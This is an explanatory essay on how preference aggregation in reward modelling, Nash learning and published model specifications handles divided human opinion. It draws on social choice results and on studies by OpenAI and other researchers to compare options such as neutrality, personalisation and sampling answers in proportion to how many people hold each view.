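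These figures assume an unlimited number of judgements, a free score for each answer, only two possible answers, and training that reaches its mathematical optimum. The first assumption matters a great deal when opinion is close. With 1,000 judgements from an evenly divided population, about a third of samples would show one side ahead by at least 51.6% to 48.4%. At a tilt of 50, that lead turns equal odds into 96 to 4, so chance alone could give the model what looks like a firm position. Developers rarely collect nearly that many judgements on a single pair of answers. They rely on the reward model to generalise from other questions, which adds other kinds of error.

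Reducing the judgements to majority votes before training makes the amplification worse. Once A has won 51–49, the training data contain no record that anyone preferred B. The best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is then infinite, and only the limits of the training procedure keep the learned gap finite. An exact tie gives no majority label, so whoever prepares the data has to drop the pair or break the tie.

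Halpern and colleagues call the wider effect preference collapse. Under strong optimisation, a model concentrates on a few high-scoring answers even if the scores would support a broader range. Some researchers therefore keep a single reward model but limit how hard they optimise against it.

### Why the other answers matter

A Borda-like rule can choose a compromise, but whether it does may depend on an answer nobody wants. Suppose A is a firm yes, B is a firm no and C is a balanced summary. Half the annotators rank them A, C, B and half rank them B, C, A, as in the earlier compromise profile, so all three get the same score.

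Add D, a vague answer that both sides consider worse than C but better than the opposing view. The rankings become A, C, D, B and B, C, D, A. A and B still have an average share of 50%, but C's rises to 67% because everyone prefers it to D. C's score is now about 0.53 above A's and B's, and at a tilt of 50 the model would almost always produce C, the balanced summary. Supporters of Borda might welcome this result because everyone can tolerate C, while critics complain that the rule rewards bland answers. It is odd, though, that the result depends on including a poor answer in the comparison set, since nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C.

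Near-copies of an answer can also change which answer ranks first. Developers usually generate the answers for comparison with a language model, which may phrase one point in five ways and another in only one. Suppose 55% of annotators prefer B to A, 60% prefer A to C, and B and C split evenly. A and B then each average 52.5% against the other two answers. Adding a paraphrase of C puts A ahead, because A does better against C than B does, while adding a paraphrase of A puts B ahead.

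Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that the standard fit has this weakness. They proposed weighting each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the set. Two paraphrases of C then share roughly the weight that one would have had.

The remedy requires a measure of distance between answers, and it assumes that people's preferences change only gradually with distance. That assumption may fail on the questions that divide people. "The village should build at site A" and "the village should build at site B" differ by one letter, so a measure that mostly tracks wording would treat them as nearly identical. The developer needs a measure that separates answers by what they recommend.

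### When the reward model ignores unanimous judgements

The Borda result assumes that each answer can have its own score. In practice, the reward model computes scores from features of the answer, so changing one answer's score changes others too. The resulting ranking can violate even Pareto efficiency, which Borda satisfies.

Suppose the score depends only on length and must rise or fall in proportion to it. P has 100 words, Q has 150 and R has 600. Everyone prefers P to Q, because Q says the same thing less crisply, but 80% prefer R to both because it is much more thorough. The comparisons with R dominate the fit because R differs so much from the others in length, so the best overall fit rewards length. It therefore scores Q above P, although every annotator prefers P.

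No score based only on length could match both judgements in this example. Luise Ge and colleagues proved a stronger result in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), for cases where each annotator's ranking fits a linear score, meaning a weighted sum of features. Any one annotator's score then respects every unanimous judgement, but the Bradley–Terry fit can still violate one. So can any method in a large family that penalises wrong predictions in a similar way. In 2026, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy extended the result to scores that use polynomials of limited degree.

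Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how much linear scores must change to respect the annotators' judgements. They add a separate correction to each answer's score and compute the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous judgement and, when there are no cycles, every majority judgement. If there are cycles, their fuller version drops some majority judgements but no unanimous ones.

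In one example, three answers sit at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear score can rank them only from left to right or from right to left. If the end answers each firmly take a side and the middle one is balanced, no linear score can put the balanced answer first, even if everybody likes it best. A correction of just over 1 to the balanced answer's score would put it first.

The corrections apply only to answers that annotators have already compared, but a deployed reward model has to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also choose a linear score that limits violations without the corrections. On a real dataset with separate labels for each annotator, this score produced about 16% fewer violations than the ordinary fit.

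For a divided group, though, satisfying every majority judgement is a questionable aim. The method requires the same minimum gap between two scores whether the split is 51–49 or 99–1, and no minimum gap at 50–50. It would be reasonable to enforce unanimous judgements strictly and give narrow majorities less effect.

### Welfare loss and Nash learning

As with rankings, a fit that is consistent with every comparison can still select an answer that does much less good than another. In *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025), Paul Gölz and colleagues calculated how large this loss can be. They give everyone utilities between 0 and 1 and assume that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, where a number η sets how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. When η is 10, someone whose utility is 0.1 higher for one answer picks that answer 73% of the time, and someone whose utility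 is 1 higher almost always picks it.

An even split in votes can hide a large difference in welfare. Suppose 32 people would gain 1 unit from answer A and nothing from B, while 68 would gain 0.1 from B and nothing from A. The 68 pick A by mistake often enough that the expected vote is almost exactly 50–50. A is worth 32 units and B only 6.8, so a rule that picks B produces less than a quarter of the welfare that A would. A coin toss would produce 19.4 units on average.

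Gölz and colleagues prove that if the developer removes the penalty and always produces the Borda winner, the worst-case ratio grows at least in proportion to η and at most in proportion to η². With one comparison per annotator, no rule can guarantee a ratio much below η/2 when η is large. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this bound.

Nash learning treats training as a game between two versions of the language model, without using scores. Both versions answer the same question, and each version's payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers its answer. The developer trains a version to do as well as possible against its strongest opponent, usually by having the model compete with earlier versions of itself. For one question with a fixed list of answers and no penalty, the result is a maximal lottery.

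The maximal lottery helps when majorities form a cycle. In the near-tied cycle of 101 villagers, B and C have equal Borda scores, so a reward model scores them equally. The maximal lottery produces B five times as often as C because it also accounts for B beating C. Exact copies of an option don't affect the lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can, however small the difference.

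Nash learning can still amplify small margins. Without a penalty, a 51–49 majority for A makes the model produce A every time. Developers add a penalty here too, and the odds of A are then the starting odds multiplied by e to the power (p − 0.5)/τ, where τ is the penalty's weight. At 51–49, equal starting odds become 62 to 38 if τ is 0.02 and 88 to 12 if τ is 0.005. Reward-based training with a weight of 0.02 (a tilt of 50) produces A 88% of the time rather than 62%, but the two methods measure success on different scales, so the same weight doesn't necessarily restrain both equally. At 50–50, the penalty again returns the model to its starting odds.

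### When the answer affects other people

When an AI system helps to allocate kidneys or donated food, the people affected can't opt out individually, as a user can by ignoring advice or asking for a different answer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, analyse such systems by how they affect each person's welfare compared with choosing at random. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, they can calculate the effect on everyone from one list of numbers, the system's "impact".

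Suppose a village uses a system for noise complaints and parking complaints, which are equally common. Half the villagers always want leniency and the other half always want strictness. The lenient half have 3 units at stake in each noise case and 1 in each parking case, while the strict half have 1 in each noise case and 3 in each parking case. A vote on either kind of case ties. But if the system is lenient about noise and strict about parking, each villager gains an average of 0.5 units per case over a coin toss. If it always sides with the lenient half, they gain an average of 1 unit per case and the strict half lose 1. A rule that nobody may end up worse off than under a coin toss would exclude always siding with the lenient half, and Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximise total welfare within limits of this kind.

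The gain depends on people reporting their stakes honestly. If the lenient half claimed to have 10 units at stake in parking cases, the calculation would give them their way on both issues. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that two methods remove the incentive to exaggerate: a separate vote on each kind of case, and random dictatorship. In the village, neither does better than a coin toss. They also find that ordinary training on pooled judgements amounts to random dictatorship in the special case where annotators always pick the answer they prefer and who labels a question doesn't depend on the question. Annotators then have no reason to exaggerate, but this stops being true as soon as developers tilt the model towards the higher score.

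### What OpenAI asked the public

Developers also set defaults by writing rules. OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) compares them with the views of about 1,000 people, roughly a third of whom lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 questions on which the ideal behaviour might be subjective. Three of the answers came from a model that OpenAI had instructed to represent different realistic opinions, and the fourth came from its existing model GPT-4o.

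OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Some of the 80% agreement may come from the model's training rather than the Spec's rules, because the model that applied them had itself learned from human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges. The average is also weak evidence about divided questions. When people are evenly split between two answers, any fixed ranking agrees with half of them. If the figure counts pairs of answers, an average of 80% could therefore mean that a quarter of the pairs were exactly tied and that 90% of people agreed with the model's ranking on the rest.

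OpenAI based its changes to the Spec on preferences that participants held in common. It looked for patterns in their disagreements with the model's rankings and turned these into proposed changes. After internal review, it adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. This is a sensible way to find mistakes in the rules, but it does not resolve questions on which participants were evenly divided. OpenAI lists "cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone" among the study's limitations and suggests that future work could define several defaults for people with different values.

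### The reasons behind the rankings

The participants also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published this part of the data, which covers 986 questions and about 15,000 criteria. Ratings run from −10, for something the model should avoid, to 10, for something it should do.

The criteria show that one group can want incompatible things. One question was about the economic advantages of polygyny (a man having several wives) in rural Senegal. One criterion was that the model should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user requested it, and another was that it should include relevant Islamic context. Both had positive average ratings.

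Hitzig and colleagues score an answer by adding up the criteria it meets, each weighted by its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This formula reproduces two problems from earlier voting theory. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, its average is 0, so it counts for nothing, exactly as if all 16 were indifferent. And a criterion rated only by the person who wrote it, who gave it a 10, counts for 10 points, as much as one that 16 people rated 5 on average. Hitzig and colleagues call the formula a simple prototype and published the raw ratings so that others could try different formulas.

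A shorter version of the dataset keeps, for each question, up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. For the question about Senegal, it keeps a request for a neutral tone but nothing about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the participants' dominant views.

In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the questions, individuals preferred the higher-scoring of two new answers a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Averaging many people's rankings removes both carelessness and real disagreement, which would explain the higher match with the crowd. When two scores were close, individual choices split almost evenly. Hitzig and colleagues conclude that a low score on a contested question need not be the model's fault, because there may be "no single stable target to predict".

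### The developers' published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts", and lets users and developers override many of them. Neither group can override hard safety rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the model may adjust its tone or style to cues in the conversation, but should depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction.

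OpenAI and Anthropic both set a default of not pushing a view on contested questions. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as helping users make their own best decisions without "steering users with an agenda". Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should give balanced information on questions that are really contested, use neutral wording and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. It should also say plainly what the evidence shows when the evidence is clear.

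A user who wants a different answer can ask for one in a single sentence, which takes far less effort than changing a pension. But they first have to notice that the answer reflects a default, and unlike a pension enrolment, a fluent paragraph doesn't include a form that shows them they have a choice.

Models don't always follow published rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tests how well 16 models follow the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using other models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 79% on average. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions and worse at avoiding political manipulation.

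### Alternatives to taking one position

Researchers use the term pluralistic alignment for methods meant to preserve disagreement instead of averaging it away. The simplest method is to set out the main views. On average, CoVal participants gave a positive rating to a criterion that answers should include arguments for and against a universal basic income. This suggests that many people want balance, at least on economic policy, and one balanced answer can serve both halves of a divided group.

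When an answer summarizes several views, somebody still has to decide which to include and how much space each gets. Equal space is natural at 50–50 and misleading at 95–5, and a view with many variants could crowd out the others. A proportional rule would help with the selection but not the wording. If an answer has room for five views, the rule could include any view that a fifth of people share. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objects that OpenAI is "either naive or disingenuous" to imply that important context can be separated from controversy. People who disagree about a policy often disagree about which facts are relevant to it, and a summary has to start with one of those facts.

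A model that adapts to each user doesn't need a shared answer. Fitting a separate reward model for each person would take too much data, so researchers describe each user by a few numbers, such as weights on a common set of reward models, and estimate those numbers from a handful of the user's choices. Halpern and colleagues report several methods of this kind. On matters of taste, such as the length of an answer, there seems to be little reason for a 50–50 split among other people to affect the answer a user gets.

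On political questions, the same methods would give people answers that match what they already think. Halpern and colleagues cite researchers who want limits on personalisation for this reason. A system can also guess wrongly, and someone who gets a conservative or progressive answer because of their phrasing may never find out that others get a different one. OpenAI requires an explicit instruction, which partly solves this problem because users know what they asked for.

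Third, the model could give each answer as often as people in the population would. Halpern and three colleagues developed a version of this in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the annotators' split on each pair of answers, without first sorting the annotators into groups. The developer can then pick one of these reward models at random for each conversation. Minority answers still appear over many conversations, which suits creative work, where models otherwise tend to repeat the same few answers.

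Sampling a model's answers in proportion to how many people hold each view is poorly suited to advice. A user who asks once sees one answer and doesn't know it was picked at random. Two people with the same problem may get opposite recommendations. If 30% of people believe something false, a model that matches the population will assert it 30% of the time. Developers must also choose which population to match, since a question that splits 50–50 in one country may split 90–10 in another.

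Finally, the model can decline to take a side. It can still describe the views at length, as both companies' rules intend, or it can give a short refusal. One criterion that CoVal participants rated positively was that the model should stay neutral on basic income unless the evidence was overwhelming. Declining is especially useful for a system with many millions of users, because a small push in one direction, repeated that often, could shift opinion in a way that no single adviser could. OpenAI gave the risk of mass manipulation as one reason for not simply adopting what participants preferred.

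It is hard to decide which questions a model should stay neutral on. Participants disagreed with the Spec over criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, but an even split among annotators on those topics would not justify neutrality, because one side may be wrong. The case for declining to answer is stronger on questions of value, but refusing still has consequences. A parent who has to decide tonight what to tell a child gets no help from a model that declines to give a recommendation, and will probably do whatever they were already going to do.
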